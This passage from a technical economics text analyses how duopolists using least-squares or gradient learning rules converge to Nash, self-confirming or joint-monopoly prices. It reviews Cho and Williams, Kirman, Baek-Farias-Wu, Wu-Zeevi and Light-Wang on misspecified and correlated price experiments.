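The theorems require conditions on the gain, the estimates and the differential equation. The usual conditions on the gain are that the gains sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1/t meets both. If the gains had a finite sum, learning could stop too early. With gains of 1/t², for example, two firms with the constant model would keep about 23 per cent of their initial shared error forever. The condition on the squares limits the total variance of the noise, so the estimates eventually stop fluctuating. Marcet and Sargent also let agents weight recent data more heavily early on, provided that the gain eventually behaves like 1/t.

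The estimates must also keep returning to a bounded region from which the differential equation leads to the rest point. Otherwise, a long run of unlucky shocks could carry them away permanently. One can either prove that they return or build the return into the learning rule. Marcet and Sargent build it in with a projection facility. The modeller picks a set of admissible estimates and a slightly smaller set inside it. When an update would take the estimates out of the larger set, the agent discards the update and goes back to a point in the smaller set, such as its last estimate there. Marcet and Sargent interpret this as agents ignoring observations that conflict with their prior views.

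When these conditions hold, the estimates converge with probability 1, meaning that almost every history of shocks leads to the same limit. Two negative results require neither a projection facility nor a proof of boundedness. The estimates have zero probability of settling on an admissible belief that is not a rest point, as long as the belief lies away from the edge of the admissible set and the regressors vary enough there to identify the coefficients. They also have zero probability of settling on the rest point if the differential equation has an eigenvalue with a positive real part there.

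Margaret Bray's market, in which the price depends on people's forecasts of it, illustrates both possibilities. Averaging past prices converges to the equilibrium if a one-unit increase in the forecast raises the actual price by less than one unit, but beliefs move away from the equilibrium if the price rises by more than that. In the duopoly, the corresponding number for a shared error is C/(2B) = 0.35. It cannot exceed one half, because the model assumes that C is smaller than B.

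A constant gain fails the condition on the squares, so Williams uses a weaker result from a 1997 book by Harold Kushner and George Yin. It compares learners with smaller and smaller gains, whereas the earlier result followed one learner through time. As λ goes to zero, the probability that the estimates stray from the path of the differential equation by more than any given distance, over any fixed stretch of τ, also goes to zero. This result, called weak convergence, allows for permanent fluctuations at any particular gain and for rare large departures. For example, with λ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05, each firm's estimate under the constant model keeps fluctuating around 0.769 with a standard deviation of just under 0.004.

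Kushner and Yin's theorem has its own boundedness condition, called tightness, which requires the same bound to hold with high probability in every period. Williams argues that the condition holds because a single update is unlikely to be huge, and so is any finite number of updates. This doesn't establish tightness, because a random walk with normally distributed steps has the same property and still drifts beyond any bound in the long run. Tightness has to come from the pull of the mean dynamics or from a projection rule.

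### Mean dynamics of the reaction-function model

Now let firm i believe in an intercept a_i and a slope s_i. Its intended price is

b_i = (A + C a_i)/(2(B − C s_i)),

and its average forecast error is the rival's intended price minus what the firm's line predicts:

m_i = b_j − a_i − s_i b_i.

In any one period, the forecast error is m_i + e_j − s_i e_i. Recursive least squares multiplies this error by 1 and by the firm's own price, b_i + e_i, before dividing by the second-moment matrix. Because the experiments are independent, e_i e_j averages zero, while e_i² averages σ². The two products therefore average

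m_i and b_i m_i − σ²s_i.

Call this pair g_i. The mean dynamics consist of one equation for the coefficients and one for the second-moment matrix:

d(a_i, s_i)/dτ = R_i⁻¹ g_i,

dR_i/dτ = M_i − R_i.

Here M_i is the matrix the firm would end up with if it kept its current intended price forever. Its rows are (1, b_i) and (b_i, b_i² + σ²).

The equations are easier to read after replacing R_i with the two numbers it records. One is r_i, the firm's average past price, and the other is v_i, the variance of its past prices around that average, both weighted in the way the gain implies. Inverting the matrix gives

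ds_i/dτ = [(b_i − r_i)m_i − σ²s_i]/v_i,

da_i/dτ = m_i − r_i (ds_i/dτ),

dr_i/dτ = b_i − r_i,

dv_i/dτ = σ² + (b_i − r_i)² − v_i.

Two terms change the slope. The term with σ²s_i comes from the experiments, which show no connection between the two firms' prices, so it pulls the slope towards zero. The other term, (b_i − r_i)m_i, matters when a firm's price has moved away from its past average and its forecasts of the rival's price are wrong. Suppose both firms have recently raised their intended prices. Firm i's price is then above its average, and if its fitted line has not yet adjusted, the rival's price is above firm i's forecast. This joint rise increases the slope, as if the rival were following firm i's price.

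### The only rest point

At a rest point, all these derivatives are zero. The equation for r_i then gives r_i = b_i, so the firm's average past price equals its current intended price. The equation for v_i gives v_i = σ², which is positive as long as the firms experiment. With these values, the equation for the slope reduces to −s_i = 0, so both firms must believe the slope is zero.

The equation for the intercept now requires m_i = 0, and with a zero slope this means a_i = b_j, so each firm's intercept is the other's intended price. Both firms charge their ordinary best replies:

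b_1 = (A + C b_2)/(2B) and b_2 = (A + C b_1)/(2B).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives (b_1 − b_2)(1 + C/(2B)) = 0, so the two prices are equal, and the common price is A/(2B − C). The only rest point has both intercepts at the Nash price of 0.769 and both slopes at 0.

The proof does not assume that the firms hold the same beliefs, so it also rules out asymmetric outcomes, such as the self-confirming prices of 1.280 and 0.948 that two firms with different slopes could sustain without experiments. It does require e_i and e_j to be independent, so that their product drops out of the averages, and σ² to be positive, because v_i would otherwise be zero at rest.

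### How strongly beliefs return

Close to the rest point, b_i − r_i and m_i are both small, so their product is negligible, and v_i is close to σ². The slope equation becomes

ds_i/dτ = −σ²s_i/σ² = −s_i.

The noise variance cancels. Smaller experiments produce weaker evidence against a wrong slope, but recursive least squares divides by the variance of the firm's own price, which shrinks by the same factor.

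For the intercepts, write z_i for the distance of a_i from the Nash price and p for the Nash price itself. To a first approximation,

dz_i/dτ = −z_i + (C/(2B))z_j + (C/B)p s_j.

The last coefficient, 0.538 in the running example, appears because a rival with a steeper perceived slope charges more. Each slope decays independently of the other coefficients, so the two slopes contribute two eigenvalues of −1. With the slopes at zero, the other two equations are those of the constant model, with eigenvalues −1 ± C/(2B). The four coefficient eigenvalues are therefore −1, −1, −0.65 and −1.35, for any positive σ.

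The averages r_i and v_i add four more eigenvalues of −1. This agrees with Marcet and Sargent's proof that, in their class of models, the second-moment matrix contributes only eigenvalues of −1 and the others are those of the simpler equation dβ/dτ = T(β) − β. Using the simpler equation saves a lot of work in larger models. When Marcet and Sargent applied their two-agent version to a pair of industries that learn from each other's prices, even the simpler equation had 18 coefficients, and they had to compute the eigenvalues numerically.

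With λ = 0.01, a small error in the slope halves on average in about 69 periods, whether σ is 0.05 or 0.0001. The random part of the slope's updates does not depend on σ either, because it is the gain times e_i e_j/σ². At this gain, the same linear approximation gives the estimated slope a standard deviation of about 0.07 around zero, so the slope varies quite widely even though the average pull on it is not weak. The approximation holds only in a region that shrinks with σ.

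### Why Cho and Williams find a weaker pull

Cho and Williams instead report that two of the four eigenvalues are very small and vanish as σ² goes to zero, and they describe the mean dynamics as weak in some directions. They derive these eigenvalues in their appendix by linearising g_i alone, without multiplying by the inverse of the second-moment matrix.

Their printed matrix also contains mistakes. Differentiating firm 1's expected update at the Nash point gives the following entries, where p is again the Nash price.

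| Change in | Effect on the first part of g_1 | Effect on the second part of g_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's intercept | −1 | −p |
| Firm 1's slope | −p | −p² − σ² |
| Firm 2's intercept | C/(2B) | (C/(2B))p |
| Firm 2's slope | (C/B)p | (C/B)p² |

The intercept rows match the printed matrix. In the slope rows, Cho and Williams have −2p and −2p² − σ² for firm 1, and 2p and 2p² for firm 2. Correcting these entries changes the eigenvalues, but two of them remain very small.

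| | Eigenvalues at σ = 0.05 | Eigenvalues at σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive least squares | −0.65, −1, −1, −1.35 | −0.65, −1, −1, −1.35 |
| Expected update alone, corrected | −0.0014, −0.0020, −0.83, −2.36 | −0.00006, −0.00008, −0.83, −2.36 |
| Expected update alone, as printed | −0.0009, −0.0025, −0.65, −3.72 | −0.00004, −0.0001, −0.65, −3.72 |

The corrected matrix describes a different learning rule, stochastic-gradient learning, which is gradient descent without rescaling by an estimated R. Williams treats this as a special case in which R stays fixed. With R fixed at the identity matrix, the expected update alone gives the mean dynamics, so the tiny eigenvalues do imply slow learning. If both firms share a wrong slope and their intercepts have adjusted to it, gradient learning with λ = 0.01 and σ = 0.05 needs about 35,000 periods to halve the error.

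This slow direction runs along the family of self-confirming prices p(s), where only the experiments provide evidence that the slope is wrong. That evidence is proportional to σ². A gradient learner responds in proportion to it, whereas recursive least squares scales it back up.

All the eigenvalues in the table are negative, so Cho and Williams are right that the Nash beliefs are locally stable. They argue that beliefs leave the Nash price easily partly because the pull towards it weakens as the noise shrinks. But in the algorithm they simulate, the pull close to the Nash beliefs does not weaken. A better explanation is the term (b_i − r_i)m_i, which linearisation drops. This term is divided by v_i, so when experiments are small it becomes important after only a small joint movement in prices.

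### Whether convergence has probability 1

Cho and Williams correctly claim that a gain of 1/t gives convergence with probability 1 in the constant model. The differential equations are linear, their solutions converge to 0.769 from every starting point, and a firm can always compute its best reply.

Their appendix shows that the differential equation for the reaction-function model has one rest point, which is locally stable. Estimates that start close enough to this point converge to it under the differential equation. Estimates that start far away, or that early shocks push far away while the gain is still large, may not. QuantEcon likewise notes that in Marcet and Sargent's framework, stability at the equilibrium does not by itself establish almost-sure convergence.

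A more basic problem is that the pricing formula has no valid answer once a firm's estimated slope reaches B/C = 1.43, and regressions on only a few observations produce such slopes fairly often. If intended prices stayed fixed and the experiments were normally distributed, a regression on three observations would give a slope of 1.43 or more about 9 per cent of the time, and a regression on ten would do so about 0.1 per cent of the time. Starting values that stand in for a long history make such slopes rarer still, but they remain possible when shocks are normally distributed. Cho and Williams's updating rule does not specify what the firm should charge when the slope is that high.

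Slopes just under the limit are hardly better. A firm that believes its demand line has a slope of 1.4 and passes through the Nash point would charge 19.6. If both firms charged that, the demand formula would give negative sales.

Marcet and Sargent met the same difficulty in a model of investment, where a firm's problem has no solution if it expects the industry's capital stock to grow too fast. They used the projection facility to exclude those beliefs. Williams did something similar for a monopolist learning its demand curve, by requiring the estimated curve to slope downwards by at least a minimum amount. The equivalent in the duopoly would be a cap on the perceived slope below 1.43.

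A cap makes the algorithm well defined but does not guarantee convergence. Marcet and Sargent also require that solutions of the differential equation that start in the smaller set never leave the larger one. If they do leave, the mean dynamics can repeatedly push the estimates out and the projection rule can repeatedly bring them back. In that case, their theorem guarantees only that the estimates either converge to the equilibrium or keep returning to the edge of the admissible set.

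A simple cap on the slope can fail this test. Suppose the cap is 1.2 and σ = 0.05. At the cap, the slope equation points back inside only if (b_i − r_i)m_i is less than 1.2σ² = 0.003. If a firm's intended price is 0.1 above its past average and the rival's price is 0.1 above the forecast, the product is 0.01, and the mean dynamics push the slope up against the cap. The admissible set must therefore restrict combinations of coefficients, average prices and variances, as well as the slope.

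The simpler equation dβ/dτ = T(β) − β does not show this problem because it assumes that the second-moment matrix always matches current beliefs, so that r_i = b_i and v_i = σ². Under that assumption, the slopes decay steadily from any value below 1.43, and the intercepts converge to the Nash price as the slopes decay. In the actual algorithm, R_i adjusts with the same gain as the coefficients, so it is out of date whenever prices are moving. The simpler equation gives the right eigenvalues at the rest point but can give the wrong direction of learning elsewhere.

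The claim of probability 1 would hold under two extra conditions. First, there must be a bounded set of coefficients and second-moment matrices from which the full mean dynamics lead to the Nash beliefs without leaving the set. Throughout this set, both slopes must be below B/C, and both price variances above zero, by some margin. Second, the firms' estimates must either return to the set infinitely often with probability 1, or be kept in it by a projection rule that meets the condition on its boundary.

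Because all the eigenvalues are negative, a small enough set around the Nash beliefs will do. But a theorem based on that set is not very informative, since it covers only firms whose beliefs start near the Nash beliefs and that reject any evidence that would move them far away. For a larger set, one would probably have to solve the differential equation numerically from a grid of points along the boundary, as Marcet and Sargent suggest for their investment model.

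Some evidence suggests that a larger set exists. In Cho and Williams's simulations, beliefs that have come near the joint-monopoly price return to the Nash price along paths close to those of the mean dynamics. The simulations use a constant gain and cover only a few starting points, so they do not establish convergence from every admissible belief.

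## Firms that leave the rival out of the regression

So far, each firm has known the demand formula and kept a record of its rival's prices. But many firms observe only their own prices and sales. They fit a demand curve to those figures, charge the price that maximises profit on the fitted curve, and refit it when new sales come in. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, argue that real pricing systems are more likely to work this way than to use the complex reinforcement learning studied in most research on algorithmic collusion.

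### The same belief, estimated from sales

A firm that ignores its rival believes that its sales are α − β p_i plus noise. Compare it with a firm that holds the reaction-function model, p_j = a0 + a1 p_i. Substituting that reaction into the demand formula gives

q_i = A − B p_i + C(a0 + a1 p_i) = (A + C a0) − (B − C a1) p_i.

This is a demand curve in the firm's own price alone, with α = A + C a0 and β = B − C a1. Given this curve, the firm's best price is α/(2β), the same formula as in the reaction-function model. The earlier requirement that a1 be less than B/C now means that the fitted demand curve must slope downwards.

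The two firms' estimates also match in any sample. Sales equal A − B p_i + C p_j, and the least-squares fit to a sum is the sum of the fits to its terms. Regressing sales on the firm's own price therefore gives A − B p_i plus C times the line from a regression of p_j on p_i. If the firms have the same price history, and the same starting values when they update recursively, they charge the same price, even though one of them never observes its rival's price. In the running example, the Nash belief becomes the demand curve 1.538 − p, and the belief behind the joint-monopoly price becomes 1 − 0.3p.

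The error in β is omitted-variable bias. When the rival's price tends to rise along with the firm's own, the firm loses few customers by charging more. Because its regression leaves out the rival's price, the firm concludes that demand is less sensitive to its own price than it really is.

Random fluctuations in sales affect the two firms differently, because they add an error to a regression of sales on price but have no effect on a regression of one price on another.

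### Kirman's duopoly

Alan Kirman studied two such firms in 1975. *The Long Run Outcomes and Global Dynamics of a Duopoly Game* (Bischi, Chiarella and Kopel, 2004) describes duopolists who, through ignorance or inertia, don't realise that their demand depends on each other's actions. Each maximises the profit it expects in the next period and then updates its estimates. Kirman showed that their beliefs can lead the market away from the full-information equilibrium, and that the outcome can depend on the starting conditions. In 1983 he remarked that in a sense "the model learns from the agents". *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* lists the 1975 paper among the early studies of agents with misspecified views of the world.

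The outcome depends heavily on what the firms already know about demand. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) varied the sellers' knowledge and estimation methods. They found that, in different situations, prices can converge to the Nash equilibrium, to the cooperative solution, or to one of many possible limits that depend on the initial conditions. The running example can produce all three outcomes.

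Suppose each firm knows the true own-price effect, B = 1, and estimates only the intercept. After each period it adds B p_i back to its sales, which gives A + C p_j, and averages the results. This is the constant model again, so the firms converge to 0.769 from any starting belief.

Now suppose that each firm is sure that the intercept is A = 1 and estimates only the slope. If both charge 1, each sells 0.7 and infers a slope of 0.3. Each then raises its price to 1.667, sells 0.5 as predicted, and keeps that price. Firms that start at different prices can also settle only at 1.667, the joint-monopoly price, because it is the only solution to the equations 2(B p_1 − C p_2) = A and 2(B p_2 − C p_1) = A. Firms that know one true coefficient of the demand formula can thus arrive at either the Nash price or the joint-monopoly price, depending on which coefficient they know.

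If the firms estimate both coefficients, the result depends on their opening prices. In the table, the firms charge the listed prices first and then use their regressions to set later prices, with no noise and no further experiments.

| Firm 1's opening prices | Firm 2's opening prices | Perceived slope after these | Next price | Long-run price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.2 | 1, 1.2 | 1 | 1.667 | 1.667 |
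| 1.153, 1.053, 0.953 | 1.153, 0.953, 1.053 | 0.5 | 1.053 | 1.053 |
| 0.719, 0.819, 0.719, 0.819 | 0.719, 0.719, 0.819, 0.819 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| 1, 1.2 | 1.2, 1 | −1 | 0.747 | about 1.64 |

In the top three rows, prices stop changing at once because the next observation falls exactly on each firm's fitted curve. In the bottom row, the firms first move their prices in opposite directions, so each overestimates how many customers it loses by charging more, and both charge 0.747. From then on they have equivalent data and always charge the same price as each other. That price rises to 1.108, 1.147 and 1.185, and reaches 1.57 by period 21. The more their prices move together, the closer the perceived slope gets to 1.

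Brousseau and Kirman later called these resting points self-sustaining equilibria. In the running example they are the self-confirming prices p(s) and their asymmetric counterparts. *Learning Cycles in Bertrand Competition with Differentiated Commodities and Competing Learning Rules* (Anufriev, Kopányi and Tuinstra, 2013) reports Kirman's finding that firms learning from real price data can reach only some of these equilibria.

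The product of the slopes from regressing p_2 on p_1 and p_1 on p_2 is the squared correlation between the two prices, which is at most 1. Two firms that settle at the same price must have the same perceived slope, so that slope lies between −1 and 1. Their price then lies between A/(2B) = 0.5 and the joint-monopoly price of 1.667, whereas arbitrary beliefs could support any price from 0 to 3.33.

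### Why the opening prices keep their influence

Once a firm settles at one price, its new observations carry no information about the slope. They can still move the fitted line up or down at that price, but only the earlier price movements determine its slope. Each new observation has a small weight, 1/t, and if sales match the forecast, it doesn't change the fitted line at all because there is no error to correct.

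*Learning to Play Best Response in Duopoly Games* (Wenzelburger, 2004) gives a case where this problem disappears almost immediately. Two firms sell the same good, and the market price is a linear function of their total output. Once a firm has observed the price at two different levels of total output, it can solve for the two unknown coefficients. Kirman's firms can also fit a line through two observations, but the rival's price may have changed between them, which would put the observations on different demand curves. The fitted line needn't be close to either curve.

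Cooper and colleagues' range of limits shows which prices can persist, but not which price firms would reach from an ordinary start. Baek and colleagues point out that the argument constructs a short opening history for each target price, much as the table above does. They therefore let each firm charge independent random prices for a while before it switches to its regression, and then follow the average path with a differential equation. They use A = B = 1 but C = 0.5, which puts the Nash price at 0.667 and the joint-monopoly price at 1.

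Suppose both firms start with random, uncorrelated prices that average 0.8. Each firm at first estimates the true slope of its demand and charges its best reply to 0.8, which is 0.7. Because both firms cut their prices together, their prices become positively correlated in the data. This raises the perceived slope and pushes prices back up. If the initial prices varied very little, even a slight joint movement outweighs them in the regression, and prices return to about 0.8, where a perceived slope of 0.5 sustains them.

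Suppose instead that the random prices average 0.6, below the Nash price. The best reply is 0.65, so both firms raise their prices. Prices could settle below 0.667 only if the perceived slope were negative, but the slope becomes positive as the two prices rise together. This raises prices further, until they reach the joint-monopoly price of 1. If the average starts above 1, prices fall to 1 and stop, because settling any higher would require a perceived slope above 1. Baek and colleagues prove these limits for firms with the same average opening price, as the size of the opening experiments shrinks to zero and the time spent following the regression grows without bound.

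Larger experiments bring the final price closer to Nash, because any joint movement in prices then has to outweigh more uncorrelated variation. The final price also depends on chance. In simulations that started from an average price of 0.66, just under the Nash price, about a quarter of the runs stayed near it, while the rest ended close to the joint-monopoly price.

The firms can end up above Nash even if their average opening prices differ. It is enough that each firm's average is above its best reply to the other's average, or that each is below. With C = 0.7, averages of 1.0 and 0.9 qualify. Averages of 1.2 and 0.8 do not, because the first firm starts above its best reply and the second starts below its own, which is 0.92. For two firms, the qualifying pairs make up at least a quarter of the allowed price combinations. Baek and colleagues also ran simulations calibrated to apartment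 rents in Greater Boston, with different products and a nonlinear demand curve, and again found prices above the Nash level for many starting conditions.

This makes high prices more plausible than Cooper and colleagues' construction does. The argument still requires firms to stop experimenting when they begin to follow the regression.

### Mistakes about the size of the market

The 2004 paper by Bischi and colleagues also finds history dependence, but through a different mechanism. Its two firms sell the same good and choose quantities instead of prices. They see the market price but not each other's output, and they never re-estimate demand. Each overestimates how much the market buys at any given price by a factor ε. After every period, a firm estimates total sales from the price, subtracts its own output and attributes the rest to its rival. It then produces the quantity that would be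 best if its rival produced that amount again.

Each firm's costs depend on its rival's output in a way that makes its true best reply to a rival output of q equal to 2.9q(1 − q), which rises with q and then falls. If both firms know demand, the only Nash equilibrium with positive output has each firm producing 0.655, and almost every starting point leads to it. If both overestimate demand by 8 per cent, two other steady states are stable, and so is a cycle in which outputs alternate between two levels.

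In one of these steady states, firm 1 produces 0.780 and firm 2 produces 0.472. Both firms overestimate total sales. Firm 1 thinks firm 2 produces 0.572, and firm 2 thinks firm 1 produces 0.880. Each firm's output is optimal given its belief, and the market price matches what it expects. Firm 1 earns 0.519 and firm 2 earns 0.247, compared with 0.429 each at the Nash equilibrium. The sum of profits and consumer surplus falls from 1.717 to 1.549. The other steady state is the same with the firms' roles reversed, so the starting outputs determine which firm benefits.

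A correctly informed firm can earn less than a misinformed rival. When only firm 2 overestimates demand, by 8 per cent, some starting points lead to a steady state in which firm 2 earns 0.521 and firm 1 earns 0.278.

Unlike Kirman's continuum, these extra equilibria depend on the shape of the reaction functions. Bischi and colleagues note that an earlier model by Léonard and Nishimura, in which each firm's best output always falls as its rival's rises, has a single steady state for each size of error. That steady state differs from the Nash equilibrium but doesn't depend on where the firms start.

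In *Learning the demand function in a repeated Cournot oligopoly game*, Bischi, Sbragia and Szidarovszky (2008) assume that firms know each other's costs. Each firm still has the wrong slope for demand, but it can now calculate what every firm would produce, and what the price would be, if its own belief were right. It then scales its estimate of demand down if the actual price is lower than expected and up if the price is higher.

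For example, suppose the true price is 1 minus total output, two firms each have a marginal cost of 0.1, and both believe the price at every output is 20 per cent higher than it is. Each expects a price of 0.467 but observes 0.389, so both revise their beliefs downwards. Expected and actual prices agree for every firm only when the firms believe the true demand function, so this is the only steady state.

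The firms in the 2004 model could attribute a surprising price to the rival's output. Here, firms know costs, so they can attribute it only to demand. While learning, each firm also wrongly assumes that its competitors share its current belief about demand, but this mistake disappears at the steady state.

Firms may fail to reach a steady state even when it is unique, because they overshoot if they react too strongly. In the example, suppose each firm divides the true price function by a number ε_k, which is 1 when its belief is correct, and changes ε_k by K times the price error. A small error shared by the firms is then multiplied by 1 − 0.4K each period, so it dies out only if K is below 5. Large cost differences between firms also make convergence less likely, while adding identical firms makes it more likely.

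### Least-squares learners against another method

Anufriev and colleagues study a market where firms can be either least-squares learners or gradient learners. Least-squares learners regress sales on their own price. Gradient learners estimate the slope of their profit at the current price, for instance through small market experiments, and move their price in the direction that raises profit. Neither kind observes its rivals. Demand is nonlinear, so the least-squares learners' linear regression has the wrong functional form, and it also omits rivals' prices. At the Nash equilibrium each firm charges 17.77 and earns 223.9.

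When all the firms use least squares, final prices vary widely with the starting prices, and adding a little noise to demand doesn't change this. In one simulation with ten firms, prices ended between 16.3 and 19.6, and every firm earned more than the Nash profit. The simulation stopped because prices had almost ceased to move, so these are not necessarily limits. Anufriev and colleagues cite a proof by Brousseau and Kirman that this kind of learning doesn't converge in general, though Baek and colleagues prove that prices on the average path of their linear duopoly do converge.

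A gradient learner stops changing its price only when that price is a best reply, so if every firm is a gradient learner, the only steady state is the Nash equilibrium. In a mixed market, the least-squares learners settle at self-sustaining prices and the gradient learners charge the best reply to everyone else's prices, provided the gradient learners don't adjust too fast.

In the linear duopoly, a gradient learner changes its price each period by h(A − 2B p_i + C p_j), and it learns "too fast" if the step size h is too large. If both firms learn this way and their errors are equal and opposite, the errors are multiplied by 1 − h(2B + C) each period, so they die out only if h is below 2/(2B + C) = 2/2.7 ≈ 0.74. If the rival is a least-squares learner that has already settled, the factor is 1 − 2Bh, and h only has to be below 1. At a step size of 0.85, gradient learning is therefore stable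 if one firm uses it but not if both do.

Profits depend on this stability. Suppose the least-squares learner has settled at a price of 0.9. A stable gradient learner undercuts it by charging 0.815 and earns 0.664, while the least-squares learner earns 0.603. The least-squares learner would earn only 0.592 if it also became a gradient learner and both firms reached the Nash price. Switching would also lower its profit from any other settled price between 0.769 and 1.019, so it may have no reason to switch in that range. Above 1.019, it would gain from switching.

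Anufriev and colleagues compared profits in a ten-firm market with a step size close to the stability limit. Gradient learners earned less on average than least-squares learners when most firms were gradient learners, because their prices kept swinging between too high and too low. When most firms used least squares, the gradient learners' prices settled and they earned more. (One sentence in the paper says that adding least-squares learners is destabilising, but its simulations and conclusions say the reverse.)

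When firms could switch to whichever method had recently earned them more, their choices cycled. More firms adopted gradient learning while it was stable, until it became unstable. Profits then fell, and firms returned to least squares until gradient learning was stable again. If gradient learning was stable for every mix of firms, a few firms usually still used least squares. If it diverged quickly, firms that responded strongly to profit differences abandoned it except for occasional trials.

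### Experiments that fade away

A firm might keep experimenting with its price but make the deviations smaller as it learns, to save money. This works well for a monopolist. But Wu and Zeevi (2026) show in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that when competitors who ignore each other do this, their final price can depend on chance.

When firms' price experiments fade, their estimated slopes can be wrong for two reasons. The first is random variation in sales, which can leave a permanent error if a firm's squared price movements add up to a finite total. This error disappears if the total grows a little faster than the logarithm of time, as it does under many fading schedules. The second is the correlation between the firms' prices, which can cause errors even with much larger experiments. If a firm's total price variation grows sufficiently more slowly than time, its average price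 converges, but the limit can differ from one run to the next. If the perceived slopes also converge, the limits satisfy the two equations given earlier for the self-confirming prices of firms with different slopes. Those equations have four unknowns, two prices and two slopes, so the limits also depend on the history of the run.

When Wu and Zeevi simulated two firms whose price experiments faded on the same schedule, most runs ended above the Nash price. When one firm's experiments faded much more slowly than the other's, average prices clustered around the Nash price. The firm whose experiments fade more slowly varies its price far more than its rival does. The correlation between the two prices barely biases its estimate, because the rival's small price changes can explain hardly any of the change in its sales. It learns the true slope of its demand and charges its best reply, like the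 gradient learner in a mixed market. Its rival generally keeps a wrong slope and continues to earn less than its own best reply would.

A firm can also avoid the problem by recording its rival's prices and including them in the regression. Wu and Zeevi find that firms that do this learn the true demand function and earn more than those that don't. When firms all ignore each other's prices, each has an incentive to experiment more than the rest, and Wu and Zeevi argue that this pushes them all towards experiments that never fade. Light and Wang (2026) also study continuing experiments in *Experimentation, Biased Learning, and Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, where the question is whether the firms' deviations are correlated.

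## Independent and correlated price experiments

Two firms that never stop experimenting can still settle above the Nash price if their experiments are correlated. This can happen without communication if a common cause, such as shared pricing software, tends to move both prices in the same direction at the same time.

### What the regression measures

Suppose the rival's price is k + θp_i + u, where θ is the real effect of firm i's price and u is everything else that moves the rival's price. With enough data, a regression of p_j on p_i gives the slope

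Cov(p_i, p_j)/Var(p_i) = θ + Cov(p_i, u)/Var(p_i).

The regression estimates the real effect correctly only if the last term is zero. In the duopoly θ is zero, because the firms set prices simultaneously. Once beliefs have settled, u varies only through the rival's experiment, so the perceived slope is Cov(e_i, e_j)/Var(e_i). If the experiments have correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_i and σ_j, this equals ρσ_j/σ_i.

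When the two firms' experiments are equally large, the perceived slope is simply ρ. The formula for self-confirming prices then gives

p(ρ) = A/(2B − C(1 + ρ)).

| Correlation of the experiments | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.606 | 0.496 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.769 | 0.592 |
| 0.2 | 0.862 | 0.639 |
| 0.5 | 1.053 | 0.720 |
| 1 (joint monopoly) | 1.667 | 0.833 |

Baek and colleagues likewise find that, for firms with symmetric price histories, a correlation of 0 corresponds to the Nash price and a correlation of 1 to the joint-monopoly price.

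The size of the experiments cancels out, so a correlation of 0.5 leads to a price of 1.053 whether σ is 0.05 or 0.0001. These prices are also locally stable, because all the eigenvalues of the mean dynamics at the rest point are still negative. Near that point, the slope equation changes from ds/dτ = −s with independent experiments to ds/dτ = ρ − s, so the slope approaches ρ at the same rate as it previously approached zero.

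If the experiments differ in size, the firms draw different conclusions from the same correlation. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and firm 1's deviations are twice as large as firm 2's. Firm 1 then perceives a slope of 0.25 and firm 2 a slope of 1. They charge 1.062 and 1.341, and earn 0.931 and 0.540. The firm with the larger experiments has the more accurate estimate and undercuts the other. If the correlation were perfect and the difference in size the same, firm 2's slope would be 2, above the limit of 1.43, and it would have no best price.

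### A good fit and a wrong conclusion

If two firms' experiments have a correlation of 0.5, both firms intend to charge 1.053. Each believes that the rival's price is 0.526 plus half its own. When an experiment raises a firm's price to 1.103, the rival's price averages 1.078, as the firm expects. The forecast errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the firm's own price. If the experiments are normally distributed, the errors are also independent of the firm's price, so no test on these data would reveal a fault in the firms' beliefs. These beliefs pass the same regression test that ruled out every price except the Nash price when the experiments were independent.

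The line correctly describes how the rival's price moves with the firm's own, as long as the firm's price moves only because of experiments that share a cause with the rival's. The firm errs when it uses the line to choose its intended price, because a deliberate change has no such link to the rival's price. If the firm cut its intended price to 0.868, it would expect the rival to charge 0.960, but the rival would still charge 1.053.

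A firm can weaken the false signal by adding independent random variation to its price. If firm 1 adds independent deviations twice as large as its existing ones, the variance of its price rises fivefold while the covariance stays the same, so its perceived slope drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

Learning the truth can lower a firm's profit, however. Suppose firm 1 realises that the true slope is zero and firm 2 does not. Firm 1 cuts its price to 0.868 and at first earns 0.754 instead of 0.720. Firm 2 then sees lower prices and reduces its own, and the firms settle at prices of 0.836 and 0.961. Firm 1 now earns 0.699, less than the 0.720 it started with. In the running example, the better-informed firm loses in the long run at any positive correlation up to about 0.81. Above that, it gains in the long run too.

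Wu and Zeevi's finding that sellers earn more if they include rivals' prices in the regression depends on the experiments being independent. In their model, sellers who ignore one another and keep experimenting reach the Nash price but continue to bear the cost of the experiments, with no lasting rise in prices to offset it.

### Where the correlation might come from

*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026), the retitled version of Light and Wang's paper, gives several reasons why sellers who never coordinate might run correlated experiments. Limits on how often software can query Amazon encourage sellers to update prices in batches, at similar times. Repricing services may update many clients' prices on one schedule, and some repricing tools on Amazon reset prices at night. Shifts in overall demand can prompt many systems to experiment more, and events such as Black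 Friday lower many prices together.

Shared timing alone doesn't make price experiments correlated. If two sellers both change their prices at midnight but each independently picks a direction at random, the covariance is zero. Shared sales events and resets in the same direction do produce correlation. Light and Wang assume the correlation and don't estimate its size in any actual market.

Their sellers work in batches. During a batch, each seller varies its price around a central value. It then fits a linear demand curve to that batch alone and moves its central price part of the way towards the price that looks best. Light and Wang prove that, under conditions on demand, prices converge to a conjectural-variations equilibrium, a concept that dates back to Arthur Bowley in 1924. In such an equilibrium, each firm does the best it can given a conjecture about how its rivals' prices move with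 its own. For the duopoly the condition is

p_i(2B − C s_i) = A + C p_j,

the same equation as for self-confirming prices. Economists have long objected that the conjectures in this concept seem arbitrary. Here the correlation of the experiments determines them, and the sellers need not even know that they have rivals. The result also covers nonlinear demand. The average squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, so it takes a hundred times as many periods to reduce it tenfold.

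Sellers in this model who observe all their rivals' prices reach the Nash equilibrium even if the experiments are correlated. They include those prices in the demand regression alongside their own, which separates the effect of their own price from the effect of their rivals' prices, and they hold the rivals' prices fixed when they choose their own. The firm with the reaction-function model also sees its rival's price, but this doesn't help because the firm treats that price as something its own price controls.

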